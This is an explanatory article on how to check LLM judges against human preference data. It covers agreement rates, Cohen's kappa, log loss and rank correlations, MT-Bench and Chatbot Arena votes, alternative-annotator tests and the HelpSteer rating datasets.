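# Checking automated judges against human preference data

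## What it means for a judge to agree with people

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another language model's output. It may score a single answer or pick the better of two answers to the same question. Companies use judges to compare versions of a chatbot and to fill leaderboards, and some use them to produce feedback for training new models. In each case the judge's verdict substitutes for a human reader's. The obvious test is to give the judge material that people have already graded and compare the results, which is easy to do with public collections of human votes and ratings. It is less obvious what counts as passing, because a judge can agree with people in one sense but not in another.

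### Why models grade models

A short program can check whether a chatbot chose option B in a multiple-choice test, but not whether a travel blog post about Hawaii is engaging. Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, but most open questions have no reference text, and a good answer wouldn't have to resemble one. People can grade such answers, but this takes time and money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong model instead, since it can grade at scale and explain its verdicts. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80 per cent of the time.

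Votes take time to arrive, even where they are plentiful. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena, the company behind the site, reported in June 2026 that it had collected more than 82 million votes. A month later, it added automated scores called AutoEval to its leaderboards to give a new model a rating while its votes accumulate.

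A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise comparison), or give a single answer a score (pointwise scoring). Zheng and colleagues point out that comparing every model with every other requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows, while single scores may miss small differences and tend to change when the judge is replaced. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, held the number of queries fixed and found pointwise scoring slightly better with strong judges and pairwise comparison much better with weak ones. With either method, the prompt may also include a reference solution. On ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

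Reward models, like LLM judges, evaluate answers. Developers build one by replacing the part of a language model that produces text with one that produces a single number, then training the model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the score as a proxy for human judgement. The score is mainly used in training, where a chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. A reward model's standards are in its weights, whereas an LLM judge takes them from a prompt that anyone can rewrite. As *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, a typical reward model scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins. The order of the two answers therefore cannot affect the result. Wu also counts judges that write critiques as reward models, calling them generative reward models, but below, "reward model" means only a model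 trained to give a score.

### Votes, ratings and labelled pairs

The simplest record of human preference is the pairwise vote, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena also lets voters declare a tie or reject both. Voting is quick and doesn't require voters to have a rating scale in mind. But a vote doesn't show how good either answer was, and the winner may only be the better of two bad answers.

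A pointwise rating is a number given to one answer, say from 0 to 4. Raters often give an answer several ratings, for qualities such as correctness or clarity. An analyst can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, with equal ratings counting as a tie, but can't recover the ratings from a comparison. A drawback of ratings is that people use scales differently, so one person's 3 is another's 4.

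A preference pair is a prompt with one answer marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". The dataset's builders assign these labels once, from votes or ratings or perhaps by planting an error in one of the answers, and the labels then serve as an answer key. Reward models train on such pairs, and many benchmarks for judges consist of them. The format doesn't record how divided people were, so a pair on which nine readers in ten agreed looks the same as one on which five in nine did.

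### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. For a judge and a person, it estimates how often their verdicts would match on material like that in the test. The rate depends heavily on how ties are handled. Random guessing gives 33 per cent agreement when "tie" is allowed as a third verdict and 50 per cent when ties are left out.

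*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research ideas, reports that two LLM judges gave exactly the same verdict as human annotators on 64 and 65 per cent of comparisons, while the annotators matched one another on only 44 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from one rater declaring a tie where another saw a winner. Raters of either kind directly opposed each other in only about a tenth of cases. The judges' higher match rates therefore don't necessarily mean that they understood people better than people did.

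The agreement rate has a second weakness, which an invented example illustrates. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and prefer the stronger model's answer in 80 of them. A "constant" judge picks the stronger model every time, regardless of what the answers say. A "selective" judge also picks the stronger model 80 times, but not always in the same comparisons as people.

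| People preferred | Judge picked | Constant judge | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Stronger model | 80 | 70 |
| Stronger model | Weaker model | 0 | 10 |
| Weaker model | Stronger model | 20 | 10 |
| Weaker model | Weaker model | 0 | 10 |

Both judges agree with people in 80 comparisons out of 100. Yet the constant judge misses every case in which the weaker model did better, and the selective judge catches half of them. Cohen's kappa separates the two. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that the raters' overall voting habits would produce by chance:

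$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People choose the stronger model 80 per cent of the time and the constant judge always does, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the selective judge, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

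In real data, judges with similar rates of agreement can have different kappas. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9 per cent, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 56 per cent for GPT-5-Thinking and 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few samples, the difference in kappa is uncertain. The margin on kappa for the combined verdict of the study's three judges was about 0.2 either way. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which three evaluator models answered "false" for nearly every item in one category. They agreed with one another at a high rate but had a low kappa, because they disagreed about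 which few items should be marked "true".

Kappa corrects only for habits that show up in the categories used to compute it. Suppose an analyst relabels the hundred comparisons by screen position, "left" or "right", with each model appearing on either side half the time. Every rater then chooses left about half the time, chance agreement falls to 0.5, and both judges score 0.6, including the constant judge. Labelling by position can also make kappa too low. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks and found that the standard loading code for RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs, put every chosen answer in position A. In that layout, the judge's share of "A" verdicts is both its observed agreement and its chance agreement, so kappa is 0 for every judge, good or bad. After the researchers shuffled the positions, kappas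 on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the headline figure. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human votes, their judges agreed with people 79 to 85 per cent of the time but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance agreement alone would not produce one this large. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A more likely cause is that the agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. RewardBench has no ties, so it shows the effect of chance more clearly. GPT-4o's agreement there was 88 per cent and its kappa was 0.745, about what chance agreement of one half would give.

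Whether 0.745 is good depends on how often people agree with one another, which is often called the human ceiling. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked chatbot responses for violations of a rubric. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time (kappa 0.76), so the judge has little room to improve by this measure.

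For ratings, kappa has a weighted form (quadratic weighted kappa) that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Many studies report a correlation instead. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses both and explains that correlation measures a linear relationship, while kappa measures actual agreement. A judge that rates every answer exactly one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same rating.

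### When the judge gives a probability

A verdict of "A is better" has the same form whether the case was obvious or a coin toss. Some judges can supply more, namely a probability that a person would prefer A. For reward models the probability usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a difference of about 1.39 in favour of $i$ means $i$ wins 80 per cent of the time. During training, a reward model's developers adjust its scores until the chosen answers are likely to win.

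Log loss measures how good such probabilities are. It is the average, over all comparisons, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the person's verdict, and lower is better. A judge that always gives 50 per cent has a log loss of 0.69. In the example above, a constant judge that puts the stronger model's chances at 80 per cent each time has a log loss of 0.50. If it gives 99 per cent instead, its verdicts and agreement rate stay the same, but its log loss rises to 0.93, which is worse than always giving 50 per cent. Log loss is therefore the measure to use for deciding how far to trust a judge's confidence.

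The word "calibration" also causes confusion because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, a judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that people agree with it in about 80 per cent of the cases where it gives a probability of 80 per cent. In the broad sense, calibration means any checking or adjustment of a judge against human labels, including using a few labels to correct its average scores. Arena calls its AutoEval ratings calibrated, presumably in the broad sense. Narrow calibration is useful, but it does not mean that a judge can tell cases apart. The constant judge that always gives 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated and has a kappa of 0.

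Few studies of LLM judges report log loss or any other measure of narrow calibration. Norman and colleagues left such measures out because most of the companies whose models they tested do not release the token probabilities needed to compute them.

### Agreeing on the ranking

Many users of a judge want to know which model is better and do not care about any single answer. They combine the verdicts into a ranking of models, often by fitting the Bradley-Terry model again, this time with one score per model. They then compare this ranking with the one from human votes, usually with a rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Spearman's rho has the same range and is the ordinary correlation between the rank numbers.

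The constant judge already shows that this is a separate matter. Its kappa is 0 and it ranks the two models correctly.

More generally, a judge can rank models correctly even when its single verdicts are mediocre. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 70 per cent of comparisons, and a judge returns the human verdict with probability 0.65, whichever model won. With balanced labels, that is a kappa of 0.3. The judge will then favour X in 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 56 per cent of comparisons. X's margin above one half shrinks from 20 points to 6, but X still comes out ahead, as it would for any judge accuracy above one half. However, distinguishing 56 per cent from an even split takes about 260 verdicts, while a 70 per cent preference needs only about 20 votes.

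Judges also tend to make errors where they matter least. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for models far apart, and pairs that are far apart make up most of a typical ranking. Single human votes are also noisy, so even a judge that always sided with the majority of readers would disagree with the many voters in the minority on a given answer, which would lower its agreement rate.

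All this assumes that the judge errs in the same way for every model. If it favours one developer's style by more than the 6 points left in the calculation above, the order reverses, and collecting more verdicts will not correct it. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *JuStRank* to testing judges on single answers without regard to which system wrote them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports that a judge that behaves the same way for every model is enough to recover the ranking when answers have two quality levels, but not when they have three or more. For example, a judge that gives full marks to both middling and good answers will place a model that is always middling above one that is usually good and sometimes bad.

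In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) directly tested how often the optimistic story holds. They had five judges re-grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each in both orders, and computed verdict agreement and rankings from the same items. They had preregistered the prediction that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8.

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
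|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

All the judges had low kappa, but only some ranked the models well, and with a median tau of 0.67 the prediction failed. Flash-Lite and Haiku support the optimistic view. On 22 of the 23 model pairs with a clear human preference, they needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce its direction reliably, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of the pairs. Luna's ranking was little better than random. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain the result, and a ranking of nine models is coarse, so these numbers are not a reliable way to rank the judges. They do show that we can't assume a judge will rank models well overall when its individual verdicts agree only modestly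 with people's.

A high rank correlation may also come mostly from easy pairs, where the two models differ widely in quality. Gao and colleagues built automatic rankings with a rho above 0.9 against Chatbot Arena, but agreement fell sharply when they looked only at models of similar quality. Developers usually have to choose between similar models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. Gao and colleagues also found that the judge with the best record on single answers was not reliably the best at ranking models. The human order can also be fragile at the very top. Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes can change which model leads Chatbot Arena, so a judge that reverses the top two may not have made a mistake.

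### Three questions for every dataset

All of these measures depend on the data as well as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when validating medical concepts, and 0.24 once the concepts had been altered. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) recommend checking a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it. Anyone who relies on a public dataset instead needs to know how closely its labels resemble the ones they would have collected themselves, which depends on who gave the labels, what question those people answered, and what the compilers filtered out.

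A judge's agreement with people is agreement with particular labellers, so it matters who they are. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-Bench votes were more robust than those from Chatbot Arena, and think this is likely because MT-Bench used expert annotators and carefully built prompts.

The answer a person prefers may not be the correct one. JudgeBench labels its pairs for objective correctness. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 judges on MT-Bench but was close to last on JudgeBench.

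Filtering is the easiest of the three to overlook. Han and Kim started with a release of 135,634 comparisons, and their filters kept 65,636. One step removed every vote for a tie or for "both bad", which made up more than a quarter of the comparisons left at that point. The judges could still return a tie, and did so in 12 to 22 per cent of comparisons after the two orders were combined. Each of those ties counted as a disagreement because the filter had removed all the votes that could have matched it.

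## MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena votes: where the 80 per cent figure comes from

The best-known figure for how well LLM judges agree with people, "over 80 per cent", comes from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. It covers only the comparisons in which both the judge and the person picked a winner. With ties included, agreement between the same judge and voters falls to 66 per cent. The study's chatbots and its judge, GPT-4, are long out of date, but researchers still test new judges on these votes.

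### The questions and the voters

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions for MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, and three open models with 13 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA).

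The 58 people who compared the answers were mostly graduate students. The study calls them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they were not necessarily specialists in each question's subject. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions, could skip up to five, and could look at a reference solution for some questions, such as those on maths and reasoning. Their instructions closely followed GPT-4's prompt, including the list of qualities to consider and the warning to ignore length, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly.

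The human judges cast about 3,000 votes. Six models make 15 pairs, so 80 questions with two turns each gave 2,400 possible comparisons, an average of about 1.25 votes per comparison. Only comparisons with at least two votes can show how often people agree with one another, so the estimate of human agreement is based on much less data than the full set of votes.

The second set of votes is a random sample of 3,000 from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena. These voters, from 2,114 IP addresses, wrote their own questions and were not paid. Each conversation has one vote, from the person who started it, so the Arena data can't be used to measure how often people agree with each other.

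### What the 80 per cent leaves out

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If it picked the same answer both times, that answer won, and if its verdict changed with the order, Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie. They then calculated agreement across all comparisons, treating a tie as a third possible verdict, and again across only the comparisons in which both raters picked a winner.

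| Votes | Raters | Agreement, all verdicts | Agreement, winners only | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4 and human | 66% | 85% | 36% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Two humans | 63% | 81% | 34% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | GPT-4 and human | 66% | 85% | 35% |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Two humans | 67% | 82% | 33% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 and human | 64% | 87% | 37% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 and human | 54% | 83% | 49% |
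| Chatbot Arena | Claude-v1 and human | 53% | 84% | 52% |

The "winners only" column excludes ties declared by people, ties declared by the judge, and every case in which the judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers, so judges aren't penalized for being inconsistent when the order changes. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 are at least ten points behind GPT-4 when every verdict counts, but only three or four points behind in the "winners only" column, which leaves out about half of their comparisons.

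In a rough reconstruction of all 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, the two picked the same winner in about 54 per cent and opposite winners in about 10 per cent. Both called a tie in about 12 per cent, and in the remaining 24 per cent one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The 10 per cent is reassuring if a developer only worries about the judge contradicting people, but the 54 per cent is the relevant figure if the judge needs to find the human winner in every comparison.

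The lower figure slightly understates how often GPT-4 and people preferred the same answers, though. People had been told to avoid ties, while GPT-4's ties include every verdict that changed with the order of the answers. Some of the mismatch therefore reflects a difference in what counted as a tie rather than in which answers were preferred.

### Closely matched models

The average also depends on which models were in the study, since agreement ran from 70 per cent for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100 per cent for the most unequal ones, again excluding ties. LLaMA-13B, for example, won only 2 per cent of its coding comparisons, and a judge needs little skill to see that GPT-4 wrote better code than it did.

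Someone choosing between two current frontier models is comparing a close pair, at the low end of the range, so the 85 per cent average is the wrong figure to rely on. Even 70 per cent may be optimistic, because it excludes ties, which are probably more common between close models. GPT-4's verdicts also changed with the order of the answers much more often when the models were close. The low kappas that Han and Kim found on recent Arena votes also suggest weak agreement on close pairs, although their way of counting a judge's ties makes the kappas look worse.

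The judge may not be at fault. People also disagree when two answers are about equally good, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with one another at each gap. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) partly address this in *Beyond correlation*, which re-examines the MT-Bench comparisons with at least three human votes. In the 38 of these that set GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, an average of 74 per cent of the voters sided with the majority, while GPT-4 as judge did so in 61 per cent of comparisons. People agreed less about this pair than about Alpaca and GPT-3.5 (81 per cent), but they still sided with the majority more often than the judge did. With only 38 comparisons, this is weak evidence.

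### How high is the human ceiling?

GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 matches a person's preferences better than another person does, partly because the sample is small. If we treat the votes as independent, the margin of error on the four-point difference is about four points.

A second reason is that the two figures measure different things, as Zheng and colleagues show with an example. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is one in three. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people, so its score is twice the human figure even though it did no better than the first two voters.

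The same thing happens with any number of voters. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A, then

$$P(\text{two people agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{best possible judge agrees with a person}) = \max(p,\, 1-p)$$

If a share $p$ = 0.8 of people prefer the same answer, two people chosen at random agree 68 per cent of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 80 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than two people agree with each other.

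Zheng and colleagues suggest using the agreement between individual voters and the majority instead. For non-tie votes, voters agreed with the majority 90 per cent of the time on the first turn and 91 per cent on the second. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 85 per cent of the time on both turns, no more often than it agreed with single voters. With ties included, the first-turn gap is wider: 81 per cent for voters and 67 per cent for GPT-4. The typical voter was closer to the majority than GPT-4 was, which fits poorly with the study's statement that GPT-4's judgements "closely align with the majority of humans".

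But 90 per cent is too high a ceiling, because each voter's own vote counts towards the majority. If two people vote by tossing coins, they agree half the time, and each then matches the majority perfectly. They split the other half of the time, which the study's rule counts as half a match. Their agreement with the majority is therefore 75 per cent, but no judge could match either of them more than 50 per cent of the time on average.

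The formula above gives a better estimate. If two people agree 81 per cent of the time, the best possible judge would agree with a person between 81 and 89 per cent of the time. The higher value applies if every comparison is equally contested, and the lower one if people are unanimous about some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. GPT-4's 85 per cent is in the middle of this range, so we can't tell from these votes whether it had reached the ceiling.

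A ceiling this low may also explain why newer judges haven't overtaken GPT-4. The best judge that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 only matched the 85 per cent agreement GPT-4 had reached on the MT-Bench votes three years earlier. Better judges may also agree less with the graduate students because they notice mistakes the students missed.

### When people think again

All of this treats a person's first vote as correct, but the MT-Bench voters had a chance to reconsider. When a vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the page showed GPT-4's explanation under a notice that "a judgment" disagreed with the voter's choice. The voter could call the explanation wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and ask to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues report that people found the explanation reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their vote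 in 34 per cent.

On a favourable reading, GPT-4's verdict reflected something the voter had overlooked, such as one answer's failure to follow an instruction. Some first votes would then have been careless, and voters would have agreed with GPT-4 more often after some thought. If they had switched to its choice in a third of the non-tie disagreements, agreement would have risen from 85 to about 90 per cent.

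The other reading is that a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not it is right. The design can't rule this out, because only voters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw a contrary argument. Perhaps a third of the voters who agreed with GPT-4 would also have switched after reading a confident case for the other answer. A test would have to randomly assign explanations for either answer to both voters who agreed with GPT-4 and voters who disagreed. "Reasonable" is also a weak endorsement, since more than half of the people who used the word kept their vote.

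The ceiling set by human agreement can rise considerably when raters talk to one another. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, asked three doctoral students whether 43 machine-written suggestions for improving commercial websites were useful. Working alone, the students reached a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.38. After they debated their disagreements and changed nine labels, it rose to 0.72.

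GPT-5.4, as judge, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 with the students' majority, and GPT-5.5 had 0.591. Chowdhury and colleagues take the average kappa between pairs of students, 0.724, as the human ceiling, and conclude that the two judges reach 67 and 82 per cent of it. The 0.724 almost certainly describes the students after their debate. Both judges would exceed a ceiling based on the pre-debate figure of 0.38. Neither figure seems a fair ceiling. The judges took no part in the debate, so they had no chance to be persuaded. But the study compares the judges with a majority and the students with each other, which favours the judges for the reason shown in the A, A, B example.

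The sample is also too small to rank the two models. With 43 items, the margin of error on a kappa of this size is roughly ±0.25. Adding one sentence that asked GPT-5.4 to judge more conservatively raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, nearly as large a change as the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

### Contested and uncontested cases

Elangovan and colleagues make a more general objection to comparing a judge's agreement rate with the human one. When two people disagree about an item, their agreement on it is zero, so a third rater's agreement with them can't be lower. On contested items, then, even random verdicts seem as good as human ones. The researchers confirmed this in a simulation. When enough items were contested, a random labeller appeared to agree with the human majority better than people agreed with one another.

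They found the same pattern in real data. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels for each pair of sentences, recording whether the second sentence follows from the first. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Over the whole dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.72 against the human majority, and people scored 0.70 among themselves. On the items where all five people agreed, which made up 58 per cent of the dataset, the model scored 0.83 and people 1.00. On the most contested 16 per cent, the model scored 0.37 and people 0.04.

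Part of this contrast comes from the method. Choosing the items on which everyone agreed fixes the human score at 1.00, so the model can only match it or score lower. A sixth person, whom the comparison doesn't include, would probably also have scored lower, so the gap of 0.17 overstates how much worse the model is than a person.

GPT-4's record on the unanimous items is still useful, because disagreement among people can't explain its errors there. In the MT-Bench results of Elangovan and colleagues, which cover three pairs of models, at least three voters were unanimous in 51 comparisons, and GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 40 of them. Some of the 11 misses may be ties, but GPT-4 failed to match a unanimous panel about one time in five, which one wouldn't guess from a study that puts it level with people.

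Their figures also include a real case of the constant judge from the previous section. In 26 unanimous comparisons between Alpaca and GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet picked GPT-3.5 every time and was right in 24. Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts is −0.02. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a guessing rater picks every verdict equally often, is 0.85. Elangovan and colleagues prefer kappa when the aim is to find the better of two models and the result is lopsided. Kappa makes sense for that purpose, but it can be high even though the judge might not be reading the answers.

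For questions of taste, where people may differ without anyone being wrong, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of verdicts. They group the comparisons by the most common human verdict, then measure how far the judge's mix of verdicts in each group is from the human mix. When the judges compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Sonnet's mix was closer to the human one than GPT-4's was, though Sonnet matched the human majority less often (50 against 61 per cent). Sonnet was also closer to people in how often it preferred GPT-4's answer overall. People preferred it in 53 per cent of these comparisons, Sonnet in 45 per cent, and GPT-4, judging itself, in 74 per cent. Elangovan and colleagues admit that comparing spreads can hide individual items on which the judge is badly wrong.

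They also object that measures like kappa were designed for random human errors, while a model's errors tend to repeat. The 2023 Arena results are consistent with this. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other on 94 to 96 per cent of non-tie votes, but with people on only 83 to 87 per cent. If each judge had disagreed with people independently, the judges would have agreed with each other on only about 75 per cent of votes. So they mostly disagreed with people on the same votes. Either those voters had unusual tastes or the judges shared a bias, and adding a second judge won't show which.

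### Can the judge replace a rater?

An agreement rate doesn't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one. Their test sets the judge against each human rater in turn. The analyst leaves out one rater, $j$, and checks on every item how many of the remaining raters the judge matches and how many rater $j$ matches. Whoever matches more gets a point, and both get one if they are level. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the judge's share of points and $\rho_j^h$ the rater's. The judge beats rater $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

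$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost compared with human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers and at 0.2 when they are experts, who cost more. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where they used 120 comparisons and three of the expert voters. With the basic prompt, no model beat any of the three voters, despite the generous allowance. GPT-4o came closest, with an average $\rho_j^f$ of 0.77.

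Almost all of these comparisons had exactly two raters, which makes the 0.77 easier to interpret. If the raters disagree, a judge that sides with either of them beats one and draws with the other. If they agree, the judge draws with both by giving the same verdict and loses to both by giving a different one. So it loses only when it contradicts two raters who agree. GPT-4o lost 23 per cent of the time, and the raters agreed in 66 per cent of comparisons, so it contradicted them in roughly a third of the comparisons where they agreed, counting ties as verdicts. This is a worse record than the one in 51 unanimous panels, but those panels were larger and their cases presumably clearer.

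A judge that fails the test is not necessarily worse than people. The judge has to be shown to be good enough, and each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons. When Calderon and colleagues drew repeated samples and had GPT-4o reason step by step, it beat 40 per cent of the experts on average, not far below the pass mark. They also note that disagreement among the raters makes the test harder to pass. MT-Bench is also public, so the models may have seen it in training, which should, if anything, have helped them.

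The test requires the same group of people to label every item, which rules out most large collections of votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, removes this condition. It needs at least three human labels per item, but not the labellers' identities. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the judge's and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if there is enough evidence that alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. A human alpha of 0.28, for example, allows a drop of 0.072.

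In simulations with 200 items, where the right answers were known, the test passed 98 per cent of judges that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5 per cent of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35 per cent of the 201 combinations tested, and in 47 per cent when each judge used its best prompt. Judges that could pass usually did so with about 100 items.

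The collection doesn't include MT-Bench, but it includes MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Alpha among the human raters in MultiPref is 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, so the model agreed with the remaining raters more than another person did. Using either of two versions of GPT-5.6 instead lowered it to 0.24. That drop is within the allowance, but a judge is also required to have a result that can't be put down to a lucky sample.

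Passing the test means little for many preference datasets. Most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues tested had a human alpha below 0.2, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. They advise using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. The three MT-Bench experts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, which is well above that level if we treat the two measures as roughly equivalent.

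## HelpSteer ratings: checking scores attribute by attribute

A vote for one answer over another doesn't show why the voter preferred it. The HelpSteer datasets, which the chip maker Nvidia has released since 2023, contain human ratings of separate qualities such as correctness and verbosity. An analyst can use them to distinguish a judge that misses factual errors from one that gives higher scores to long answers. The raters appear to agree with one another unusually well, in large part because of how Nvidia's researchers selected the ratings.

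### Four datasets

Zhilin Wang is the first author of the papers on all four datasets. For the original dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (*HELPSTEER*, 2023) collected 10,459 prompts and had an Nvidia model write four answers to each. Many prompts were office tasks with a long reference text, such as writing a summary. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the answers. Each answer had one annotator, who rated it without comparing it with the others. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained.

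A year later, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) took more than 95 per cent of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt had two answers, mostly from Nvidia's models, and at least three of about 1,000 annotators rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more annotators rated the answer. The dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. All the annotators were again in the United States, and the researchers left out prompts that were not in English or contained code.

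The same annotators had also compared the two answers to each prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons with the annotators' written reasons. An annotator could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but could not declare a tie.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven options for 40,476 new pairs of answers, covering science, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who compared code, for example, needed experience as software engineers. This dataset has comparisons rather than ratings, so checking separate attributes requires the earlier two datasets.

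### What the annotators rated

Annotators gave each answer five ratings from 0 to 4.

| Attribute | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useless, misses the point of the request | Does everything the user wanted |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong, or attempts the wrong task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
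| Complexity | Language that a child can follow | Language of an expert in the field |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Long or wordy for what the user asked |

A high rating is good for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but complexity and verbosity only describe the answer. One example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a British band contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for each of the first three attributes and 0 for complexity and verbosity. An answer that makes the same point in a full sentence is equally correct but gets only 3 for helpfulness, with 2 for verbosity. In another example, an answer that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence.

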